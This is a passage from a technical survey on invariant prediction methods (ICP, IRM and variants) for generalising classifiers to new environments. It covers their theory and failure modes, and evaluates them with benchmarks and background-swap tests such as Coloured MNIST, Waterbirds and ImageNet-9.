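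When the assumptions fail, ICP's errors tend to be mild. Peters and colleagues prove that, even with hidden variables or interventions on Y, the variables ICP identifies given unlimited data are still causes of Y, though possibly indirect ones. The proof assumes that no effects cancel out exactly and that the environments differ through outside influences. An analyst can violate the second assumption by dividing the data badly. For example, if someone splits the fields by high and low satellite readings, growth in the high group will exceed what rainfall predicts, and rainfall will fail the invariance test. An analyst who has to split a single dataset should therefore use something that the label does not affect, such as distance to a college.

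### When invariance identifies the causal model

How the environments differ determines whether invariance leaves only one candidate. Wang and colleagues give a precise condition for linear models in which each environment adds its own disturbance to the variables but not to the label. They call a prediction rule invariant if its mean squared error is the same in every environment. This requirement is weaker than ICP's and allows hidden confounders. In the warmth example, the only rule based on rainfall with equal errors in both regions uses the true coefficient, 1.

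Their condition requires one group of environments to have stronger disturbances than another, on a weighted average, for every variable and every weighted combination of variables. If it holds, the causal rule is the only invariant one. It fails for the original two regions because they differ in rainfall but not in the satellite's noise. Any rule that gives the satellite a weight w and rainfall the weight 1 − w has an error variance of (1 − w)² + w² in both regions. Infinitely many rules are therefore invariant, and the causal one (w = 0) is less accurate than the one with w = 1/2.

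In the region with the older satellite, however, the error variance for the same rules is (1 − w)² + 4w², which matches the other regions only if w is 0. The condition now holds because, on average, the region with erratic rainfall and the region with the older satellite have stronger disturbances than the first region in both variables. Wang and colleagues present the same three-variable model but let the noise of both X₁ and X₂ change between environments, so only X₁ passes.

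Disturbing every variable at some point is not enough under the weaker definition of invariance, which needs more varied environments than ICP does. If the analyst drops the first region and keeps the other two, a rule that adds 1/6 of the satellite reading to the rainfall has an error variance of about 0.83 in both, compared with 1 for rainfall alone. ICP would still reject the pair of rainfall and satellite reading, because the best weights for them differ between the two regions.

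Wang and colleagues call the condition nearly necessary. They prove that it is required when each environment disturbs at most one variable, as in these examples, but not in general. The result is useful for researchers who can choose their interventions, but someone who downloads photographs from two countries usually cannot choose what differs between them.

If several sets are invariant, an analyst can also report the uncertainty instead of choosing one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, assign each set a prior probability, then adjust it by how well a single relation shared by all environments explains the labels, compared with a separate relation for each environment. With enough data, the probability concentrates on the true set if only one set is invariant, and it concentrates faster when the environments differ more. If several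 sets are invariant, the probability spreads over them. For the two original regions, it would be divided between rainfall alone and the pair, so rainfall would have a probability near 1 of belonging to the invariant set, but it would remain uncertain whether the satellite belongs. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, adding a third environment resolved a similar ambiguity.

These are probabilities that a feature belongs to an invariant set. Wu and colleagues state that they adopt the invariance assumption without appealing to causality. A high probability is evidence that the feature is a cause only if the conditions that link causes to invariance also hold.

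### The cost of the search

Each added variable doubles the number of sets to test, so 25 variables give more than 33 million sets. Wang and colleagues report that ICP and a related method took over half an hour at that size.

Gu and colleagues prove that no shortcut is likely to work in general. They consider a simple version of the problem with two environments, linear relations and perfect knowledge of how all the variables vary together. The task is to decide whether any set of variables has the same regression slopes, not all zero, in both environments. Checking one set takes only two regressions, but deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard. An algorithm whose running time grew only moderately with the number of variables would therefore also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The result holds even when the environments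 differ enough to single out one answer. If that belief is correct, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonably accurate estimate of the invariant rule in every case.

This describes the worst case, and methods can avoid it by assuming more. Wang and colleagues minimise the largest error in any environment plus a penalty on how far it exceeds the average error. Such functions can have many false minima, but under their condition on the disturbances, and with a large penalty, every point where the search could settle lies close to the causal coefficients. Wu and colleagues use an approximation that let them analyse all 6,169 genes in the yeast data without first selecting a few, though it is not guaranteed to find the best set.

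Gu and colleagues penalize each variable according to how much it makes predictions differ between environments, and they limit the size of the variable sets they examine when calculating the penalty. Raising the penalty gradually moves the solution from the most accurate rule on the pooled data to the invariant one. Their reason for using an intermediate penalty is that the invariant rule can discard useful information. If 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, with camels on sand at the same rates, an invariant rule ignores the ground, although the ground helps distinguish the animals in any new environment where the figure is above 50%.

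All these methods require someone to list the candidate variables in advance. A photograph contains only pixels, so methods such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM) have to learn the features while searching for invariance.

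## Training a network for invariance, and what the training guarantees

Running ICP directly on pixels is infeasible, because even the small two-colour pictures in the main IRM experiment consist of 392 numbers each, which have about 10¹¹⁸ subsets. An animal can also stand anywhere in the frame, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to its outline. In IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the choice of variables with a representation that a network learns to compute from the whole image.

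### An objective with two levels

IRM splits the model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the image into one or more numbers, such as a hump score, and a classifier w turns those numbers into a prediction. The risk Rᵉ is the model's average error in environment e. The objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w
subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

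The first line on its own is ERM, and the second adds the invariance requirement. With the usual measures of error, this requirement means that the average label of images with a given value of Φ is the same in every environment. A representation that contains only the colour of the ground fails the requirement in the two imagined countries, because images with green ground show a cow more often in one country than in the other. A representation that is the same for every image can meet the requirement, but its error is high, so it is a poor solution to the first line.

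The objective has two levels because testing a single Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment. Repeating this every time Φ changes is too slow for a large network.

### The penalty in IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which turns the requirement into a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The first term is the ordinary error, and the second is the squared gradient of that error with respect to w. If the gradient is zero in an environment, scaling all the predictions there slightly up or down would not reduce the error. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

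For half the squared error, the slope is the average of Φ·(Φ − Y), where Y is the label. The penalty is therefore zero when the average of Φ² equals the average of Φ·Y in each environment. This condition gives only one equation per environment, however many features the network computes.

Fixing w prevents the network from shrinking the penalty without changing any prediction, which it could otherwise do by making Φ smaller and w larger. Arjovsky and colleagues also considered penalising the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. In their small model with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂, that penalty jumps at the point where Φ stops using X₂. As Φ shrinks X₂, the best classifier compensates by putting more and more weight on it. Training moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to find such a point, whereas the squared slope changes smoothly.

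### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey. Arjovsky and colleagues made a coloured version in four steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, then flip the code with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
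4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in all three environments. The colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but 10% in the test environment, where the correlation reverses. In this dataset the digit is a cause of the label and the colour is an effect of the label. A classifier that used only the colour would be right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

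| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using only the digit | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 clearly reduced the network's use of colour but did not eliminate it, since the IRMv1 network lost about four percentage points of accuracy in the test environment, while the network trained on grey images lost almost none. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output. The curves for the different environments diverged at extreme outputs, and they suspect this is because few images produce such outputs.

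Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the IRM settings behind the 66.9% were those with the best worst-case accuracy across the training and test environments. Someone without labels from the test environment could not have chosen them this way. They repeated the experiment with squared error and many random settings. IRMv1 still generally had a much lower test error than ERM, but the network that best minimised the IRMv1 objective in training did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting 0.

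They also reduced the task to two yes-or-no features, the digit's group and its colour, with labels of −1 and 1, so the penalty can be calculated by hand. When the digit and the colour both point to label 1, the ERM rule outputs 0.89. When the digit points to 1 and the colour to −1, it outputs −0.31, so it follows the colour. The slope of the risk is about −0.042 in one training environment and 0.042 in the other, which makes the penalty about 0.0018 in each. The rule that uses only the digit has no penalty, but its risk is 0.375 in both environments, compared with 0.17 and 0.27 for the ERM rule. The digit rule has the lower total only when λ is above about 87. Despite its small penalty, the ERM rule is wrong for 90% of the test images.

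### The guarantee for linear data

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in training carries over to all environments under certain conditions. The label must be a linear function of hidden variables Z₁, plus noise that is independent of Z₁ and has mean zero. The model's only input is a linear mixture of Z₁ and other variables Z₂, and Z₁ must be recoverable from this mixture. Z₂ may be related to Z₁ and to the noise in any way. For instance, Z₁ could be causes of the label and Z₂ its effects.

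Let d be the number of input values and r the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent directions it keeps. If a linear predictor is invariant across more than d − r + d/r training environments, and those environments differ enough from one another, then it is invariant in every environment. The theorem does not require a list of candidate causes or normally distributed data.

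The guarantee's weak point is the number of environments it requires. For an input of 392 values, a representation that keeps half of the directions needs more than 198 environments, and one that keeps a single direction needs more than 783. The Coloured MNIST experiment had two, though the theorem doesn't cover it anyway, since the network is nonlinear and flipping a label is not the kind of noise the theorem assumes. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two environments were often enough in practice, but they tried and failed to find a similar guarantee for nonlinear models.

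### Combinations of background features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied classification with unlimited data. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of others changes. If everything is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor exactly when there are more environments than changing features. Otherwise, the lowest-risk solution always uses some of the changing features.

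This can happen because several changing features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose a model has one score for green ground and another for blue sky, each with independent noise of variance 1. For cows, the scores average 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these. Neither score is invariant, but their sum is, because in both countries it averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels, with variance 2.

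Suppose an outline score averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, also with variance 1, and the two animals are equally common. The outline alone misclassifies 16% of the pictures, and the sum of the ground and sky scores alone misclassifies 2%. Using both the outline and the sum lowers the error to about 1%, so IRM selects a model that uses the background. In a third country where the ground and sky scores average −2 and −1 for cows, the same model would misclassify 93% of the pictures. Adding the third country to the training data would rule out every combination of the two background scores.

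The remedy is to train on more environments, but real backgrounds differ in many ways at once, including light, vegetation, season and camera height. Even in the linear case, training on the twenty camera traps used by Beery and colleagues could exclude at most nineteen such features.

More environments may not help a nonlinear network. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs similar to the training data, and all the features for other inputs. Its penalty is tiny because it rarely uses the changing features in training. With 100 changing features, one version differs from the invariant predictor on at most about four training images in a million. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on almost every image. If the background correlations are also reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong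 on nearly every image.

This proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRMv1 objective, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model memorise what each one looks like. Still, the result rules out a general guarantee based on a low penalty, and users would most want such a guarantee for distant environments.

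### A zero penalty without invariance

The penalty can also be exactly zero for a predictor that is not invariant even in the training environments. Kamath and colleagues show this with a small change to Coloured MNIST. The digit now agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment the colour again agrees only 10% of the time. For a digit that points to label 1, the best rules under each objective are:

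| Objective | Output when colour agrees with digit | Output when colour disagrees | Risk in training environments | Risk in test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full objective gives a rule that ignores colour, while IRMv1 gives one that depends on colour more than ERM's does, because two opposite errors cancel in its penalty. Among digits that point to 1, when the colour also points to 1, the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so an output of 0.96 is too high. When the colour disagrees, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so an output of 0.29 is too low. Scaling all the outputs up would reduce the error in the second group and increase it in the first, and at w = 1 the two effects balance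 exactly.

They also balance for every other rate at which colour agrees with the label. Adding more environments therefore does not exclude this rule, although it may no longer have the lowest risk. The full objective, however, can exclude colour in this problem with any two environments where colour agrees with the label at different rates.

The damage in this example is limited to confidence. All three rules follow the digit when choosing a label, so all three are right 90% of the time in the test. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed the digit and colour separately.

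Sampling error causes the opposite problem. In a version of the original task with three training environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities slightly, for example from 25% to 24.5%, to imitate random variation in a finite dataset. Only the rule that always outputs 0 then had a penalty of exactly zero, so strict enforcement excluded every useful rule. The penalty weight λ therefore has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to tolerate chance differences, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

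Full IRM can also select an invariant predictor that works poorly in other environments. Kamath and colleagues describe two features that are each invariant alone but not together, so an invariant model can use only one. IRM selects the feature that is informative for more of the training inputs, but that feature is almost never informative in other environments. An animal's feet could be such a feature, if they are easy to see in the training pictures and tall grass hides them elsewhere.

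### Labels that the object determines completely

The label noise in Coloured MNIST affects the result. The colour is copied from the noisy label, so it carries information about the label that the digit does not. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that in most datasets labelled by people, the background adds no such information, because annotators who can see an animal clearly label the image by the animal's shape. In a version of Coloured MNIST where the colour likewise added nothing to what the digit showed, IRM did no better than ERM.

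Their simplest example has an outline score, which is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and a ground score, which is usually 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Take a classifier that outputs "cow" when

outline + 0.9 × ground − 0.95

is above zero. A cow on sand scores 0.05 and a camel on grass scores −0.05, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment. No other classifier can do better, which means it satisfies the invariance requirement when error is the share of wrong answers. It satisfies it however many environments there are. But if the ground somewhere new is greener than any in training, with a score of 2, a camel scores 0.85 and the classifier outputs "cow".

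Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information while still predicting well. If ground and outline agree 90% of the time, a representation of both carries about 1.47 bits per picture, while the outline alone carries 1 bit and still allows perfect accuracy. In practice, they extend IRMv1 with a further penalty on the variance of the network's output.

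The bottleneck cannot replace invariance in every case. Suppose that recognising the animal requires two object features in combination, the labels are noisy, and the ground predicts them better than the object features do. The ground is then both simpler and more accurate, so compression favours it, and only the invariance requirement penalises using it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the method with both terms generalises in two linear settings, namely regression with a noisy label, given enough environments, and classification in which the object features contain all the information the input has about the label. The proof for classification requires the object features in a new environment to stay within the range seen in training. They also prove that without this condition, no deterministic method can guarantee success in such a classification task when the training examples leave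 a gap between the two classes.

In a synthetic test with three environments, where the object determined the label, ERM misclassified 42% of cases and IRM 45%, but neither made any errors once the bottleneck was added. On real photographs, including the camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Ahuja and colleagues report that ERM with the bottleneck did well on all the datasets. Adding the invariance penalty gave a worse result on one of them, which they think better tuning could fix. These results support the bottleneck more than the invariance penalty.

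### A background that is the same in every environment

The simplest failure occurs when the background is itself invariant, as it was when 90% of cows stood on grass in both countries, and it can occur however the penalty is written. Suppose the colour in Coloured MNIST agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training environments. A rule based on colour would meet the full IRM requirement and be right for 90% of the training images, compared with 75% for a rule based on the digit. IRM would therefore produce the colour rule, as ERM would, and raising λ would not change that. The colour rule would still be right for only 10% of the images in the original test environment.

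The same could happen in a study of several hospitals. If all of them X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, the look of a portable X-ray could predict severe disease equally well in each. Adding another hospital would help if it used the machine differently, but not if it had the same habit.

How far invariance extends beyond the training environments depends on how environments can differ. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which a single number between 0 and 1 describes each environment. Even data from every environment below 0.25 do not reveal which predictors stay invariant above it, because a predictor's relation to the label can start changing there. They also prove that, for inputs and labels with finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify the invariant predictors if the probabilities follow a sufficiently regular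 formula (an analytic function). Coloured MNIST follows such a formula because its makers chose one, but nobody has a comparable description of how photographs differ between countries.

### How the penalties perform now

Later work has mostly changed the penalty or the way training enforces it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two procedures for enforcing the IRMv1 penalty on two versions of Coloured MNIST. With the first, the training and test losses were 0.69 on both versions, the loss of a model that gives both labels equal odds for every image. With the second, IRMv1 reached a test loss of 0.47 on one version, compared with 0.73 for ERM, but stayed at 0.69 on the other. The paper's own alternative, MRI, reached 0.29 and 0.64 respectively with the second procedure. The method of enforcement can evidently matter as much as the objective.

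Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, offer an explanation for the colour that remains after IRM training. Let b be the model's weight on a spurious feature. When b is small, using the feature lowers the error roughly in proportion to b, while a penalty like IRM's grows roughly with b². Halving b halves the benefit but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so some small weight remains worthwhile at any finite λ. For an idealised penalty of this kind, they derive the weight that remains:

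b = (a − μ) / (m + λγ)

Here a is the strength of the feature's association with the label, μ is the strength of standard regularization towards small parameters, m describes how quickly the error rises if the weight is too large, and γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. With a = 0.8, μ = 0.1 and m = γ = 1, the weight is 0.7 with no penalty (λ = 0), 0.07 at λ = 9 and 0.007 at λ = 99. If γ is 0, as it is for a background that behaves the same in every environment, λ drops out of the formula and the weight stays at 0.7.

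IRM's actual penalty has further terms, which make its behaviour less regular. In experiments by Wang, He and Cui, the model's use of the spurious feature did not fall steadily as λ rose. The penalties they tested also damaged the useful features sooner with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192. Some other penalties, which match the average features across environments, removed the spurious feature completely at a finite strength. But Arjovsky and colleagues note that such matching can push a model away from a cause of the label if that cause is more common in one environment than in another.

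The theory held up in small nonlinear networks, but Wang, He and Cui tested it on constructed data, including a task based on MNIST, not photographs. Evidence from less artificial data is mixed at best. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents software for testing models on data from several sources, cites a case study in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM improved little on ERM, and its performance depended on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation was. The next section covers DomainBed, a broader comparison that tests such methods on images.

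### What one can say from a low penalty

A low IRMv1 penalty means that rescaling the model's outputs would not reduce its error much in any of the training environments. What counts as low depends on the problem, since the ERM rule that followed colour had a penalty of only 0.0018. It helps to report the penalty next to that of an ERM model, and to include the accuracy because a model that always outputs 0 has zero penalty.

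The penalty is informative only when researchers calculate it on images that the network did not see in training. A network that has memorised every training label has a squared-error penalty of zero in every environment, whatever features it used.

A more direct check is to group such images by the model's output and compare the average label in each group across environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues did for the coloured digits. This would expose the rule that passed the IRMv1 penalty while relying on colour, because its output of 0.29 corresponds to an average label of 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. If the averages match and the model predicts well, researchers can reasonably claim that its outputs mean the same thing in those environments. They can extend the claim to a new environment only if the training environments already differ in the ways the new one might. The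 model could still be using the background, and testing for that requires pictures in which the background changes and the animal stays the same.

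## Testing the model in new environments and on changed backgrounds

A low penalty describes only the training environments, so researchers usually test a model's accuracy in a new environment too. Papers often treat high accuracy there as a sign that the model uses causes of the label. The evidence for this interpretation is weak, and the best of it comes from tabular data, where people can say which features are causes.

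### Causal features in sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that use only causes of the label with models that use all available features. They collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several environments. In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are groups of people of different races.

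They sorted the features by hand, after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, the groups looked like this:

| Group | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them | Obesity, diet, current smoking |
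| Anticausal | The label almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease |

They then trained about 42,000 models on the different groups and on all the features together. They chose among models by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, and only then looked at results in the new environment.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to the new environment. The causal models had the smaller loss only when predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome.

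In all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment. This is odd, because a model using the anticausal features alone did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of the tasks it did extremely badly in the new environment.

Training for invariance did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM and similar methods, and none of these methods beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features. ICP identified causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it.

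To check whether they had misclassified some features, Nastl and Hardt removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task, which took another 468,000 models. Almost no selection of features did better than the full set. The exception was predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where some models did better without the feature that records which skill the question tests. Nastl and Hardt cannot explain this, but it does not favour the causal models, since the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

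### Why the theory survives

In theory, a rule based on the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error if the data include all the direct causes, the process that generates the label stays the same, and the other variables can change by any amount. In a particular environment, another rule may have a smaller error.

In the rainfall example from the discussion of ICP, one rule predicts grass growth from rainfall alone and has an error variance of 1 everywhere. The other gives half the weight to a satellite reading, and its error variance is (1 + v)/4, where v is the variance of the satellite's noise. This is 0.5 when v = 1 and 0.75 when v = 2, so a researcher who tests both rules in such regions will prefer the second, which uses an effect of the label. The rainfall rule has the lower error variance only when v exceeds 3, and the other rule's error variance grows without limit as v increases.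 In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features likewise did best only after a strong shift.

Missing causes give a model another reason to use features that are not causes. In an example by Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, the label has two causes, but the data include only one of them:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁, C₂ and both noises have variance 1, and C₁ is unmeasured. Predicting Y from C₂ alone leaves an error variance of 2. X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, so X helps estimate the unmeasured cause, and the best rule using both X and C₂ has an error variance of 1.5. If the average of C₁ rises by 2 in a new environment, the mean squared error rises to 6 for the rule using C₂ alone, but only to 2.5 for the rule using both. If the new environment instead adds noise of variance s to X, the error of the rule using both becomes 1.5 + s/4, which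 makes it the worse rule when s exceeds 2.

Whether to use X therefore depends on what changes. Zuo and Wang propose a method that makes this choice for each environment using its unlabelled inputs. For instance, extra noise in X raises its variance, which can be measured without knowing Y. The method did better than fixed choices in simulations and two applications, though the gains on census income data were small. They also prove that no such method can work when a change in the missing cause and a change in X affect the inputs in the same way but require different choices.

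*CAFE* (2026) provides little evidence on whether restricting a model to causes helps, although it makes a claim that seems to contradict Nastl and Hardt. It compares ways of building new features from the columns of a table, and its own method uses an estimated causal graph as a loose guide without restricting the models to causes. On US census data, models built with this method kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of their performance when the researchers moved them to other states or to a later year. In two of the three moves, a rival method that ignored causal structure did worse than a model using the original columns.

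Nastl and Hardt argue that the burden of proof now lies with people who recommend causal methods. They mention two medical tasks where such methods might be useful, one of which is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's information system. They also cite promising results on the camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Their own study contains no images, so it can't settle whether a classifier should ignore grass. But because the models that did best in all 16 tasks could use any feature, we can't safely infer from a model's good accuracy in a new environment that it uses causal features.

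### Benchmarks that reward use of the background

The best-known comparison on images is DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020. It ran 14 training methods on seven image datasets under the same rules, and none systematically beat ERM. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it showed that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better methods.

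One of its datasets, PACS, has seven classes of object and four environments: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three environments and test on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists average accuracies on PACS of 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares methods using the same fixed image features, so that only the training objective could affect the results. ERM and IRM both reached 62.2% on PACS and were within half a percentage point of each other on two other datasets. The paper reports gains of roughly two to four points for its own method.

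These results count against IRM only if relying on spurious features lowers accuracy in the test environments, and it is not obvious that it does when the test image is a sketch of a dog. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that DomainBed's datasets, apart from Coloured MNIST, were not designed to test spurious correlations.

A small calculation shows how a benchmark can reward the wrong model. Suppose that the animal's outline is clear in 80% of photographs. One classifier uses only the outline and guesses when it is unclear. Another uses the ground whenever the outline is unclear. Their accuracy depends on how often animals stand on their usual ground:

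| Animals on their usual ground | Outline only | Outline, then ground |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (training) | 90% | 97% |
| 70% | 90% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% |

In a test country where the figure is 70%, the classifier that uses the ground loses three points of accuracy but is still more accurate than the one that ignores the ground. It is less accurate only where using the ground causes more errors than it prevents.

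Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks are like the second row of this table. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" and have sometimes taken it to mean that spurious features do little harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model depends on a spurious feature, and show that the pattern disappears under these conditions. Most of the datasets they audited still show the pattern, so they conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids spurious features.

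Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case where relying on the pattern would be dangerous. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If every test hospital also treats its patients before taking the X-ray, using the tube as a cue will raise the model's score at all of them, even though the patients who most need the model are those without a tube.

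Averages can hide such failures even in a suitable benchmark. In the test country with 70%, the classifier that uses the ground is right for every animal on its usual ground but for only 80% of the others, while the outline-only classifier is right for 90% of those others. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of pictures like these, on which models with higher accuracy in training do worse. Some groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will tend to find some groups in any large collection, so their size and the similarity of their pictures' content matter more than their existence.

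Invariant training is most likely to help when a spurious correlation reverses at test time. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious features of different strengths to medical data and reversed their correlation with the label in the test environment. Methods designed for new environments clearly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the spurious feature.

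A new environment usually differs from the old ones in many ways. If a classifier's accuracy falls at a new camera trap, the cause could be the background, a dirty lens, or a species that looks different there. Isolating the background's effect requires changing only the background.

### How to swap a background

A background swap starts with a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object. The tester keeps those pixels, replaces the rest, runs the model on both versions and records how the output changes. The result depends heavily on the replacement:

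| Replacement | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey or black | Whether the object alone is enough | Few training pictures look like this |
| Blurred original | Whether fine detail in the background matters | Green ground stays green |
| Random scene from the dataset | The average effect of changing the scene | Many new scenes resemble the old one |
| Scene from another class | The effect of a misleading background | The result depends on the class chosen |
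| Newly generated scene | The effect in a picture with plausible light and shadow | The generator may also change the object |

Suppose a classifier's output depends only on the ground, and half the scenes in the dataset are grass and half are sand. Putting random scenes behind the animals changes the output for only about half of them, because the other half get the same kind of ground they already had. Always switching to the other kind of ground changes the output for all of them. A classifier can therefore depend strongly on the background even when random replacement changes relatively few of its outputs.

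The result also depends on how many backgrounds the tester tries for each object. If each new background has a 10% chance of changing the output, independently of the others, then about 88% of objects will have at least one background out of 20 that changes it. The 10% figure describes the effect of a typical change of scene, while the 88% figure describes how often an adversary could change the output by choosing among the 20 backgrounds.

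Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a model's predictions change with the background, because the model can get different pictures wrong on each background and still make the same number of errors. This happened with the earlier classifier that depended on which way the animal faced. A tester with both versions of each picture can count the predictions that change and record smaller shifts in the model's confidence.

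### ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, an early and influential swap test. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs and vehicles, and pastes each object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain the same kind of editing, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on the background better than the drop from the original photograph does. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, models misclassified up to 87.5% of the pictures, including some with objects that they classified correctly without a background.

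Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020), builds the swap into the training data as well. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. The training set contains four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these pictures. A network that used only the background would classify those pictures correctly and the other 5% incorrectly, so researchers report accuracy in the worst of the four groups alongside overall accuracy.

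Roder and Schweighofer (2026) reran the standard methods on this dataset in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. ERM classified 93.6% of all test pictures correctly, but only 74.9% in the worst group. They then removed the 240 training pictures in which bird and background do not match, and trained again. Overall accuracy fell to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy to 33.4%. The network had evidently learned to use the bird mostly from those 240 pictures.

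Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, measured the same effect in a version of Waterbirds where every training bird appears on its matching background. Ordinary training gave 98.66% accuracy on matching backgrounds and 41.74% on mismatched ones, which is worse than chance. If the birds in the two sets of test pictures are comparable, the background determines the model's answer for at least 57% of them.

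That is an extreme case by design. Setpal and Liu report that the accuracy of a network trained on the full ImageNet collection falls from 82.92% to 74.83% when the backgrounds of the test pictures are replaced. Its training data contain many exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background, and the background is less reliable for telling a thousand classes apart. Part of the eight-point drop may also come from the editing.

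Their own training method, which uses object masks to discourage reliance on the background, raised accuracy on the mismatched birds to 73.30% but lowered it to 94.38% on the matching ones. As with the branch in Cho's forest, the model did worse when it ignored a background that would have helped.

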